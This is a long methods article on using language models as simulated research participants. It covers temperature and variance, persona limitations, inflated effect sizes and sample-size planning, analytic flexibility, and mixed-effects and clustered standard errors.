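Suppose 70% of people always answer "yes" to a question and 30% always answer "no", while a model at temperature 1 answers "yes" with probability 0.70. A large sample from either source will be about 70% "yes". If the researcher repeats the question, every person gives the same answer again, but a simulated subject in a fresh run does so with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two different simulated subjects agree with the same probability.

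| Temperature | Subjects who say "yes" | Subjects who give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% |
| People | 70% | 100% |

At low temperatures, simulated subjects answer consistently but all agree with one another. Raising the temperature makes them disagree, but only by making each subject less consistent. In the notation above, temperature changes $\sigma_w^2$ and leaves $\sigma_b^2$ at zero, so no temperature gives subjects who are each consistent but differ from one another. Varying the prompts can raise $\sigma_b^2$, but only as far as the prompts' average answers differ.

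Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*, simulated between 24 and 60 participants per experiment with an OpenAI model. They gave each participant its own random temperature between 0.2 and 1, and kept the participant's earlier answers in the model's context. Prompts with different titles, names and countries of origin produced no more diversity than the random temperatures did.

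Giving each subject its own temperature does create stable differences between subjects, but only in how reliably they give the model's most likely answer. If the model answers "yes" with probability 0.70 at temperature 1, the subjects' probabilities of answering "yes" range from 0.70 to 0.99, so none of them leans towards "no". People who disagree about a question differ in which answer they favour, not only in how consistently they give it.

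Raising the temperature may add little randomness when the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer. If a model gives a rating of 5 a probability of 0.9999 at temperature 1 and a rating of 4 the rest, then at temperature 2 the probability of a 5 is still 0.99. Twenty runs would all return a 5 about 82% of the time. Brousse and Radpour reran some of their sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, and the answers hardly changed. Their explanation is that temperature can only add randomness to the distribution the model already has.

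When a model has a range of alternative answers, a higher temperature produces more variety, but not necessarily the variety found among people. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how typical each answer was by its popularity among people, in standard deviations above the average answer to the same cue.

| | Different answers per cue, temperature 1 | Different answers per cue, temperature 2 | Typicality, temperature 1 | Typicality, temperature 2 |
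|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| People | 38.4 | 38.4 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

At temperature 2, Mistral came close to the human number of different answers per cue, and across all 490 cues it used more different words than people did (9,749 against 9,175). But its answers were less than half as typical as people's, and many of the extra words were ones that few or no people associate with the cue. At temperature 1, its answers were about as typical as people's but less than half as varied. None of the models matched people on both measures at any of the four temperatures tested.

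The best case for tuning comes from experiments with numerical decisions. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) ran nine experiments from operations management, the study of things like inventory and queues, on 11 models. The models often reproduced the original effects but not the distribution of decisions. In one experiment, participants order stock before they know the demand. People's orders for a high-profit product were spread over a wide range, while those of four of the stronger models clustered on a few values. For Llama 70B, a mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance from the human distribution in four of the nine experiments, and a wrong average was the main source in two.

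They then tried temperatures from 0.5 to 4 with Qwen2.5-32B, combined with various rules that stop the model from choosing very unlikely words. The best settings reduced the distance from the human distributions by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment. This is a large improvement for a method that requires no training, and with it the model often did as well as GPT-4 or a model more than twice its size.

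Raising the temperature also creates problems. Above about 1.5, the model often failed to return a usable number. Zhang and colleagues gave it three attempts and excluded the simulations that still failed from the final data. The best setting differed between experiments, with one needing a temperature of 3 and another 3.5 or 4, and nobody could have known this in advance. They found the settings by minimising the distance to the human answers, so the improvement partly reflects fitting to data they already had. A researcher without human data could not tune the model this way. Even a perfect match in the spread of answers would not establish that any simulated participant has a stable way of making decisions.

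### Consistency across questions

Psychologists seldom rely on one question. They measure a trait such as extraversion with a *scale* of several questions and add up the answers, on the assumption that an extravert will tend to score high on all of them. The answers must therefore correlate across people. *Cronbach's alpha*, the usual measure of a scale's reliability, depends on these correlations:

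$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{V-(v_1+v_2+\dots+v_k)}{V}$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $v_1$ to $v_k$ are the variances of the answers to each question, and $V$ is the variance of the total score. A value of 0.7 or 0.8 is a common minimum for research use.

If people's answers to ten questions each have a variance of 1, and the answers to any two questions correlate at 0.3, the variance of the total is 10 + 90 × 0.3 = 37. This is the sum of the ten variances and the covariances of the 90 ordered pairs of different questions. Alpha is then (10/9) × (37 − 10)/37, or 0.81.

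Now suppose a researcher simulates the same scale by running one prompt separately for each question and subject, and the model's response distribution for every question exactly matches the human one. As in Marks and Vollberg's separate-run version, nothing links a subject's answers to one another, so the correlation between any two questions is zero.

| | People | Simulated, one run per question |
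|---|---|---|
| Variance of each answer | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between answers | 0.3 | 0 |
| Variance of the total score | 37 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the total score | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.81 | 0 |

In a real sample, the simulated alpha would fall slightly above or below zero by chance. The simulation would pass any check of one question at a time. But the total scores would have only about half the human standard deviation, because high and low answers cancel out within each subject. A gap between two groups would therefore look nearly twice as large when measured in standard deviations.

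Asking all the questions in one session restores some correlation, though Lin argued that this may come from the conversation rather than from any trait. Simulated participants can also be too consistent. In several of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each participant made decisions over many rounds, with the earlier rounds in view. Zhang and colleagues had another model read the reasoning that Llama 70B wrote before each decision. The more this reasoning argued for repeating the same action because conditions were uncertain, the further the decisions tended to be from the human distribution, mainly because they varied too little. People in the same experiments kept adjusting their decisions and often overreacted to the latest result.

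### Do richer personas produce individuals?

A persona prompt gives a subject the same description for every question, so it can create stable differences between subjects. If the personas describe real people who have answered the same questions, a researcher can check whether the simulated subjects differ as those people do.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses four public datasets and splits each person's answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate a policy at 60 out of 100 on average and one person gives it 75, that person's deviation is 15. A model that predicts each question's average for everybody will look fairly accurate, and will correctly predict which policies are popular, without using any information about the person.

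This simple prediction beat the language models in all four datasets. In a collection of 18 studies, GPT-4.1 with a detailed persona scored 75.8 out of 100 for accuracy, and the average answer of the other participants scored 76.9. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six also tested the average answer of the other participants as a baseline.

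One can measure whether a model tells people apart by subtracting the human average for each question from both the real answers and the predictions, then squaring the correlation between the results. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variation in people's deviations from the average. Demographic details raised this to 2.19%, and a full record of the person's earlier survey answers, including psychological measures, raised it to 4.44%. No other model or setting released with those studies did better, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When Ahn and colleagues compared each participant's predictions with a different person's answers, the figure fell to 0.04% or less. The personas therefore carry real information about individuals, but very little of it reaches the simulated answers.

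In one of the datasets, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Of the variance in their deviations, 61.2% was stable between the two occasions and 38.8% was noise that no method could have predicted, so mostly random answers cannot explain a low figure. The intraclass correlation for people on these questions is about 0.61, compared with zero for subjects resampled from one prompt. GPT-4.1-mini, with personas, explained 5.28% of the variance, about a twelfth of the 61.2% that could be predicted.

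Ahn and colleagues then split the stable part, which was 61.2 percentage points, in two. Differences in how high people's answers were in general accounted for 6.4 points. The other 54.8 points were specific to the question, as when someone is unusually keen on one policy and unusually hostile to another. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

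A persona can help with a question only if it contains something relevant. The question-specific part of the model's predictions accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions. People's stable differences were about equally large in both sets. The personas may lack the information needed for the 29 questions, or the model may fail to use it. The model probably does miss some usable information, because an ordinary regression on the same records explained 9.0% of the variance in the 18 studies and 15.4% in the repeated survey. However, the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question.

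Training on human answers made the simulated subjects more varied but worse at representing particular people. Further training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers raised the standard deviation of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human figure. But the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7, and its average error in predicting the mean answer to a question rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. A researcher who checked only the standard deviation would have preferred the retrained model. Studying the spread of opinion in a population doesn't require accurate individuals, but here the averages were wrong as well.

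Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest that personas help more when people disagree more about the question. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model's default answer is probably already right, and extra details can only make it less accurate. If people are divided, the model needs information about them to improve on its default. That information has to be relevant. The paper cites earlier experiments in which irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. It also cites a study in which people with the same basic demographic attributes agreed only moderately, with a kappa of around 0.5. Age, sex, race and region leave much human disagreement unexplained, so a persona built only from them can't reproduce that disagreement.

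### Restoring the correlations between questions

Milano and Marocco's method, described earlier, addresses the problem more directly by giving each simulated subject five trait scores, which create stable differences between subjects.

Training largely restored the correlations between questions. On the 20 personality statements left out of training, the average correlation between one answer and the total of the other answers on the same trait was 0.48 in people, 0.48 in simulated subjects from the small Qwen model, and 0.49 in those from Llama-3-8B. On the measure of how well the statements grouped into the five traits, the trained Qwen model scored about 0.85, persona prompts about 0.5, and the same Qwen model with no trait information only 0.28. That last score is probably above zero because the method extracts five groups even from unrelated answers, and some of them match the human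 groups by chance.

Milano and Marocco also tried a different 60-statement personality questionnaire that the model had not been trained on. The trained version scored about 0.80 and the persona prompts 0.61 to 0.63, so the advantage was smaller. The correlation between one answer and the other answers for the same trait also fell below the human level, to about 0.41 against 0.50.

This result depends on the language model. Replacing it with a small network that received the trait scores and a numerical summary of each statement's meaning lowered the correlation between an answer and the other answers for the same trait to between 0.04 and 0.07 on new statements. The five scores create stable differences between subjects, but a system also has to predict how an anxious person, for example, would respond to a new statement.

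The simulated traits still differed from human ones, however. The correlations between the five traits had the right pattern, partly by design, but their sizes differed from the human values about three times as much as the values from two halves of the human sample differed from each other. The traits' correlations with other questionnaires were often too strong. Among simulated subjects, self-esteem correlated at 0.48 with openness, compared with 0.17 in published research, and leadership correlated at 0.46 with agreeableness, compared with 0.08. The simulated people seem to divide partly into those with good qualities in general and those without, which is cruder than how real people differ.

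The trait scores also omit most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's. Two real people with the same five personality scores can disagree consistently about a particular policy or product, but two simulated subjects with the same scores have identical response distributions for every question, so their answers differ only through random sampling. Adding more scores could represent more of these differences, but each would need human answers to train on, and the five-trait version already used answers from 15,775 people.

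## What happens to effect sizes and significance tests?

A model can reproduce the difference between two groups of people exactly and still make the effect look several times too large. This happens because psychologists usually measure a difference in standard deviations, and simulated subjects vary less than people do. The standard measure is *Cohen's d*:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two group averages and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

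### Planning a human study from model data

Suppose a reworded message raises people's agreement by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.0. Then $d$ is 0.4. If a model gives the same difference but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.25, $d$ is 1.6.

Researchers often use an expected $d$ to decide how many people to recruit. The *power* of a study is the probability that it will give a significant result if the effect is real, and 80% is a common goal. With the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

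$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| | People | Simulated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Standard deviation within groups | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Needed per group for 80% power | about 98 | about 7 |

(For $d$ = 1.6 the formula gives 6.1. The exact test needs about one more, because seven people give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.)

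A researcher who piloted this study on the model and based the sample size on its exaggerated estimate would recruit 14 people, when the study needs nearly 200. With seven people per group and a true $d$ of 0.4, the chance of a significant result is about 11%. The result would be significant only if the observed $d$ were at least about 1.16, nearly three times the true value. A significant result in the human study would therefore seem to confirm the model's estimate.

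If a model's averages match the human ones but its standard deviation is a fraction $k$ of the human one, $d$ is $1/k$ times the correct value and a sample planned from it is $k^2$ times the right size. Wu and colleagues reported that the spread of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers was 38% of the human spread, which would make $d$ about 2.6 times the correct value and the sample about a seventh of the right size.

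The averages are often wrong too. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or letters in each of 30 short moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. They had people and several models rate both versions, with negative numbers for immoral acts and positive numbers for moral ones. The $d$ values below are calculated from the averages and standard deviations they report for people and for GPT-4o-mini.

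| What changed between the two versions | Difference, people | Difference, GPT-4o-mini | $d$, people | $d$, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a classmate's exam answers, or their notes | 0.97 | 1.43 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, or to shave him | 3.42 | 0.08 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

In the exam example, the model's difference was about 1.5 times the human one, but its $d$ was 12 times the human $d$, mostly because its ratings hardly varied. The beard example is more troubling. People thought shaving the man was a different act altogether, while the model's average rating barely changed. Yet the model's $d$ of 0.6 would count as a medium effect, and about 40 runs of each version would usually make it significant.

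### P-values when runs are nearly free

Human studies are expensive, so they rarely have enough participants for a trivial difference to become statistically significant. A study that resamples a language model can collect enough outputs for a few dollars.

Suppose two prompts produce average ratings that differ by 0.01 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so $d$ is 0.04. With 100 runs of each prompt, the p-value would typically be about 0.8. With 10,000 runs of each it would be about 0.005, and with 20,000 about 0.00006. At the prices Liu and colleagues paid, 20,000 runs would cost between about 60 cents and $31.

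A significance test on resampled outputs tests whether two exact prompts have the same average answer on one model. Almost any change to a prompt moves the probabilities at least slightly, so the true averages practically always differ, and the p-value mostly reflects how many runs the researcher did. Because the runs only repeat the same two prompts (pseudoreplication), the result doesn't extend to other prompts with the same meaning, let alone to people.

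Reporting the raw difference in scale points is more useful. A researcher can decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and compare the observed difference with the shift caused by a harmless rewording. If rewording the question moves the average by 0.3 points, a difference of 0.01 between conditions is not meaningful, however small its p-value.

### Conditions with no variance

Sometimes every run gives the same answer, and then the usual statistics can't be calculated. If all the answers are identical across both groups, $d$ is zero divided by zero. If the answers are identical within each group but differ between groups, $d$ is infinite. If the variable meant to sort subjects into groups never varies, there are no groups to compare.

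Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran into this in a preregistered study, meaning that they had published their plan before collecting data. They started from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published psychology studies on large samples of people. Fourteen were unsuitable for a model that handled only text, for example because they used pictures. They gave each of the other fourteen to an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, in about 1,000 fresh runs at temperature 1. (The model is from the GPT-3.5 generation and long obsolete.)

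Park and colleagues could analyse only eight of the fourteen studies as planned. In the other six, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as uniformly as people would answer 2 + 2.

One of the six compares the moral views of liberals and conservatives, so it first asks about political orientation. Of 1,030 runs, 1,026 chose "strongly conservative", four chose "moderate" and none chose a liberal option. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, 1,023 of 1,030 chose "strongly liberal". In both versions, the model nearly always picked the last option. Someone who ran only the first version might have concluded that the model was very conservative.

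Park and colleagues retested nine uniform answers with the options reversed, and six persisted, so the layout did not produce all of them. In a moral dilemma about pushing a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, all 1,030 runs judged the act impermissible, and reversing the options made almost no difference. When they gave the model a random demographic persona in each run, all 982 runs gave the same answer. In Many Labs 2, 17% of people thought the act was permissible.

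Zero variance is a useful finding about a model. If none of 520 runs gives a different answer, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a different answer under that exact prompt is about 3/520, or 0.6%. Zero variance is much less useful for estimating an effect among people, and leaving out studies that show it makes the remaining results hard to interpret. The model matched the original finding in three of the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyse, or 37.5%. Counting the other six as failures would lower the rate to three of fourteen, or 21%. That seems too harsh, because in one of the six, the trolley study, 36% of runs approved of diverting the trolley and none approved of pushing the man, and people also approve of diverting more often than pushing.

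The problem also affects correlations, which are undefined when either variable is constant. It persists in newer models. In a November 2026 comparison described below, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each gave answers with no variance in a pair of conditions from the same study.

### Replications with older models

Three replications out of eight is a poor result, but Many Labs 2 confirmed only four of the same eight studies with real people. The individual effect sizes are more informative than the count of replications.

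| Finding | $d$, original study | $d$, Many Labs 2 | $d$, text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| Students who haven't prepared expect the teacher to call on them | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
| People trust others less when a text calls everyone "consumers" | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The scarf study counts as a success, although the model's effect is about 12 times the human one. With a $d$ of 9.25, the two sets of ratings hardly overlap, and two or three people per group would be plenty to detect the effect, whereas the human effect in Many Labs 2 calls for about 26. The consumer study counts as a failure, although the model's effect is almost the same as the one in Many Labs 2. The model's result missed the significance threshold only because the study had about 1,000 runs, while Many Labs 2 had several times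 as many people. Counting significant results can therefore misrepresent how closely the model's effects match human ones.

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) had GPT-4 answer as the participants in 154 published psychology and management experiments, most of which presented a written scenario. GPT-4 reproduced about three quarters of the main effects, in which changing one factor shifts the average answer, and 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

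The effects were also larger. Cui and colleagues expressed them as correlations, which averaged 0.24 in the original studies and 0.32 with GPT-4 across 499 main effects. GPT-4's 95% confidence interval was narrower than the human one for 97% of effects, and it contained the original effect for only 19%. That is far below the roughly 83% expected if a researcher repeated each study perfectly with the same number of people. The expected figure is below 95% because the original estimates have sampling error too.

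When the original study had found no significant main effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model's less noisy answers may reveal weak effects that the human studies were too small to detect, or that the results may be false positives. Some of the original studies surely missed real effects. But low variance would produce the same pattern if the effects were absent in people, so we can't tell from the model's data which explanation is right.

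Whichever explanation is right, a significant result from GPT-4 was weak evidence that the human study had found an effect. GPT-4 found 86.5% of all main effects significant, compared with 76.7% in the original studies. It works out that GPT-4 found about 91% of the originally significant effects. The model was only about 1.3 times as likely to give a significant result when the human study had found an effect as when it hadn't. If an effect had a 50% chance of appearing in a human study, a significant simulation would raise that to about 56%.

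A revised version of the paper covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, which are now also old. The three models reproduced 73–81% of main effects and 46–63% of interactions, but they also produced significant results for 68–83% of the findings that were originally null. They did worse on studies of race, gender and ethics.

Surveys have a similar problem. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt the personas of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the ratings varied less, and regression coefficients often differed significantly from those in the real survey. A coefficient here might be how many points higher Republicans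 rate a group than Democrats of the same age, sex and race do.

Low variance makes such errors hard to notice because it also shrinks the standard errors. Suppose a survey and its simulation each have 500 respondents per party, and ratings within a party have a standard deviation of 25 degrees among people and 8 in the simulation (invented figures). The 95% interval for the gap between the parties is about ±3.1 degrees with people and ±1.0 with the model. If the simulated gap is 3 degrees off, its interval misses the true gap by about 2 degrees, while an interval as wide as the human one would just include it.

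*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) treated the GPT-3.5 ratings that Bisbee and colleagues had collected as if real people had given them, and computed intervals that should contain the true average 85% of the time. Only 3% of the intervals contained it. They were too narrow and centred in the wrong place, and collecting more simulated ratings would fix neither problem.

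### Fifteen studies in November 2026

Better models have not removed the inflation, and in the most recent comparison they made it worse. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the smaller open model Qwen3.6-35B on 15 social science experiments. Each model simulated 4,277 participants across 45 conditions, except that Claude refused a few requests.

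Ye and colleagues compared these four with Chiron, a version of Qwen they had trained further on human behaviour. Journals usually publish averages and standard deviations, not individual answers, so the researchers took simulated answers to 63 other experiments and edited them until each group had the published average, spread and effect size. They then trained Chiron to give that whole range of answers to the same prompt.

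| | Chiron | Four general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in $d$ (25 effects) | 0.22 | 0.80 to 3.90 |
| Effects in the same direction as in people (of 42) | 38 | 33 to 35 |
| Significant in people and in the simulation (of 53 tests) | 20 | 29 to 31 |
| Not significant in people or in the simulation (of 53 tests) | 14 | 2 to 5 |

Among the general-purpose models, the Qwen model without the extra training had the smallest error, 0.80, and the three stronger models were off by 1.25 to 3.90. Ye and colleagues blame alignment training, which concentrates answers on the most typical response. This explanation fits Murthy and colleagues' results, but the four models also differ in many other ways.

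The table implies that between 14 and 22 of the 53 human results were not significant, so the general-purpose models, which found nearly everything significant, reproduced at most about a third of these null results. Chiron did much better on the null results but also missed at least 11 effects that were significant in people. It came last on a common score that rewards finding effects and ignores correctly identified null results. Ye and colleagues correctly argue that this score favours models that find everything significant, but a researcher looking for promising effects to study would still care about the ones Chiron missed.

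Chiron's error is smaller, but still too large for planning sample sizes. If the true $d$ is 0.4 and the simulation gives 0.62, a researcher would recruit about 41 people per group, fewer than half of the 98 needed. Chiron's advantage may also be smaller on other kinds of study, because the 15 test studies come from the same collection of journal experiments as the 63 used for training.

### What the simulations get right

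Simulations predict the direction of effects much better than their size or significance. In Cui and colleagues' study, GPT-4's main effects matched the direction of the human ones about 81% of the time, and the general-purpose models in Ye and colleagues' comparison matched it 79–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best evidence that simulated participants can predict experimental effects comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and used GPT-4 to simulate representative samples in each condition. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as the combined forecasts of a group of people did. The correlation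 was 0.85 in an earlier working paper by the same team, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*.

The model could have remembered published results, but the correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

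The predictions also systematically overestimated the effects. They can still correlate highly with the measured effects, because multiplying every prediction by three does not change the correlation. A simulation can therefore put ten interventions in roughly the right order and be badly wrong about how well each one works. A researcher choosing which two of the ten to test on people mainly needs the order.

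But the simulated effect has the wrong direction one time in five, and statistics computed from the model's outputs don't show when this has happened. In the study of unprepared students, text-davinci-003 reversed the effect, with a 95% interval for $d$ from −2.68 to −2.29. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) similarly observes that simulated data often agree with human data in direction, but that it remains uncertain whether the same statistical tests would lead to the same conclusions.

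### Hundreds of defensible settings

So far each study has had one simulated dataset. In practice a researcher chooses the model, temperature, persona details and question layout, and different choices would have produced different data. Psychologists call this freedom *analytic flexibility*. In research on people, many findings failed to replicate because researchers had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

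*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such choices matter. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins simulated these people with nine models, four at two levels of reasoning effort and five at four temperatures, which makes 28 combinations. Each combination was run with three amounts of demographic information and three ways of presenting the questions, for a total of 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, most of which a reviewer would probably have accepted.

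The two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 in the human data. Across the 232 configurations that gave a usable correlation, it ranged from −0.26 to 0.71. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with detailed demographics and questions asked one at a time. Changing only the temperature to 0.5 gave a correlation of 0.00, and changing it to 1.5 gave −0.18.

Some of this range is sampling noise. A correlation based on 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1, so even if all 232 configurations had the same true correlation of 0.21 (the average across them), their estimates would range from about −0.1 to 0.5. The observed range is about 1.6 times as wide, so the settings do seem to matter, but a change from 0.24 to 0.00 between two temperatures might be partly due to chance. A researcher who can rerun a simulation for a few cents can still exploit chance variation as easily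 as differences between settings.

No configuration was best overall. Those that ranked the 85 people more accurately did not reliably come closer to the spread of their answers, and a configuration's accuracy about the spread on one questionnaire did not predict its accuracy on the other. In a second study, Cummins repeated part of a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to imitate survey respondents and compared how strongly different answers were associated in the real and simulated data. Across 66 alternative configurations, the correlation between the real and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so the same method could look weak or impressive depending on the configuration.

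Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, counted 2,592 combinations of model, persona, framing, tone, temperature and number of worked examples for simulating answers to the 2024 election survey. A researcher who tries 20 independent configurations, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

Preregistration helps with part of this. Cummins recommends piloting several configurations on existing human data, then registering the chosen one along with a list of those rejected. This stops researchers from choosing a configuration after seeing the result and lets readers see which others were tried, but it doesn't ensure that the choice is a good one. Park and colleagues preregistered their study and still could not carry out six of their fourteen analyses, because they hadn't considered that a thousand runs might all give the same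 answer.

Preregistration is also easier to get around with models than with people. It works in human research largely because the data don't exist yet and are expensive to collect. A researcher using a model could produce the full dataset in an afternoon, find a configuration that gives the desired answer, and only then register the plan. One way to prevent this is to register the plan with a rule for picking the model, and then use the first suitable model released after that date, since nobody could have tuned a prompt on it before registering.

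Even then, the study has used one configuration out of many. Cummins therefore also recommends a *specification curve*, a graph of the results from every defensible configuration in order of size, which shows how much the result depends on the choice. The average of Cummins's 232 correlations was 0.21, close to the human correlation of 0.26, but this doesn't justify trusting an average over many configurations. The average depends on which models and settings are included, and nobody has a principled way of choosing them.

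## How should model runs and human data be analysed together?

A researcher has to decide what a result should apply to before calculating its standard error, because that decision determines what counts as one independent case.

Lin's workflow paper divides a study into six stages: define the goal, validate the measuring instrument, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and report claims no wider than the evidence supports. Lin wants researchers to fix the *unit of analysis*, the level at which they draw conclusions, at the design stage. It is distinct from the *unit of observation*, which is one response to one question in one session, and the *experimental unit*, which is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently. If a study runs 25 models 20 times each and averages each model's runs, it has 500 observations, but the experimental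 unit is the model and the analysis has 25 cases.

| Target of inference | Experimental unit | What the study has to sample | Where the standard error comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact prompt on one model | A run, or a session if the test has several questions | Many runs | Spread between runs |
| One model, across prompts of a certain kind | A prompt | Many prompts, with a few runs of each | Spread between prompt averages |
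| Language models in general | A model | Many models, preferably on the same prompts | Spread between model averages |
| People | A person | People | Spread between people |

Researchers cannot get the standard error for a conclusion about people from model runs, however many they collect. The runs provide a prediction, which researchers have to compare with human data.

In its 2026 report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all the questions the benchmark could have included. The two need different methods to quantify their uncertainty, but evaluators often report an average score without stating which one they mean.

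### Handling repeated runs

In the earlier example of 20 prompts with 50 runs each, the prompts' true averages had a standard deviation of 0.6 and the answers to each prompt had a standard deviation of 0.4. The naive standard error was 0.023 and the correct one was 0.135.

The simplest way to get the correct figure is to average the 50 runs of each prompt and analyse the 20 averages as 20 cases. If every prompt has the same number of runs, this gives the same answer as more complicated models. Lin recommends it when the variation within prompts is only a nuisance, but it is less useful when that variation matters.

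In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether language models, like people, tend to rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times. Each model was shown five simulated social media feeds, all containing the same statement, and then rated that statement and three new ones. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings of 100 statements. They first averaged the ratings of each statement and compared repeated statements with unseen ones. Three small open models rated repeated statements as truer, but GPT-5 nano did not. The averages hid how much ratings depended on the other posts in the feed, and separate regressions couldn't test whether repetition raised ratings of truth more than ratings of, say, interest. The researchers needed a mixed-effects model to answer those questions.

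Suppose a study asks 30 questions ("items") using 20 different prompt wordings, under a control and a treatment condition. A mixed-effects model for one answer is

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + (u_i + s_i C) + (v_j + t_j C) + e$$

- $C$ is 0 in the control condition and 1 in the treatment condition.
- $\beta_0$ is the average control answer and $\beta_1$ is the average effect of the treatment. These are the *fixed effects*.
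- $u_i$ is how far answers to item $i$ usually lie above or below the average, and $v_j$ is the same for prompt $j$. These are *random intercepts*.
- $s_i$ is how far the treatment effect on item $i$ departs from $\beta_1$, and $t_j$ is the same for prompt $j$. These are *random slopes*.
- $e$ is everything left over, including the variation from run to run.

In the R package lme4, the model is `score ~ condition + (1 + condition | item) + (1 + condition | prompt)`. The software estimates a variance for each random term, and the standard error of $\beta_1$ accounts for these variances.

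Researchers often leave out the random slopes. *Linear models and linear mixed effects models in R with linguistic applications* (Winter, 2013) uses recordings of polite and informal speech to explain why they matter. Politeness lowered speakers' pitch by about 13 hertz in one scenario and 26 in another. A model with only random intercepts lets scenarios differ in their usual pitch but assumes that politeness has the same effect in all of them. It therefore treats every extra recording as new evidence about that one effect, which leads to too many false positives.

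Bouleimen and colleagues used only random intercepts, so their standard errors for the effect of repetition may be too small. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) originally treated 837 model responses as independent, then refitted its models with only random intercepts. The intraclass correlation was 0.27 for prompts and 0.19 for countries, and the main result remained significant, although random slopes would have made this a stricter check.

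*Cluster-robust standard errors* leave the data alone and correct the standard error afterwards. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tests of language models:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, and $D_c$ is the sum of the signed differences between the answers in cluster $c$ and the overall mean. In a study with repeated runs, a cluster is all the runs of one prompt. If runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, these differences largely cancel, and the result is close to the naive standard error. If the runs of each prompt are identical, the differences all add up, and the formula in effect counts each prompt once.

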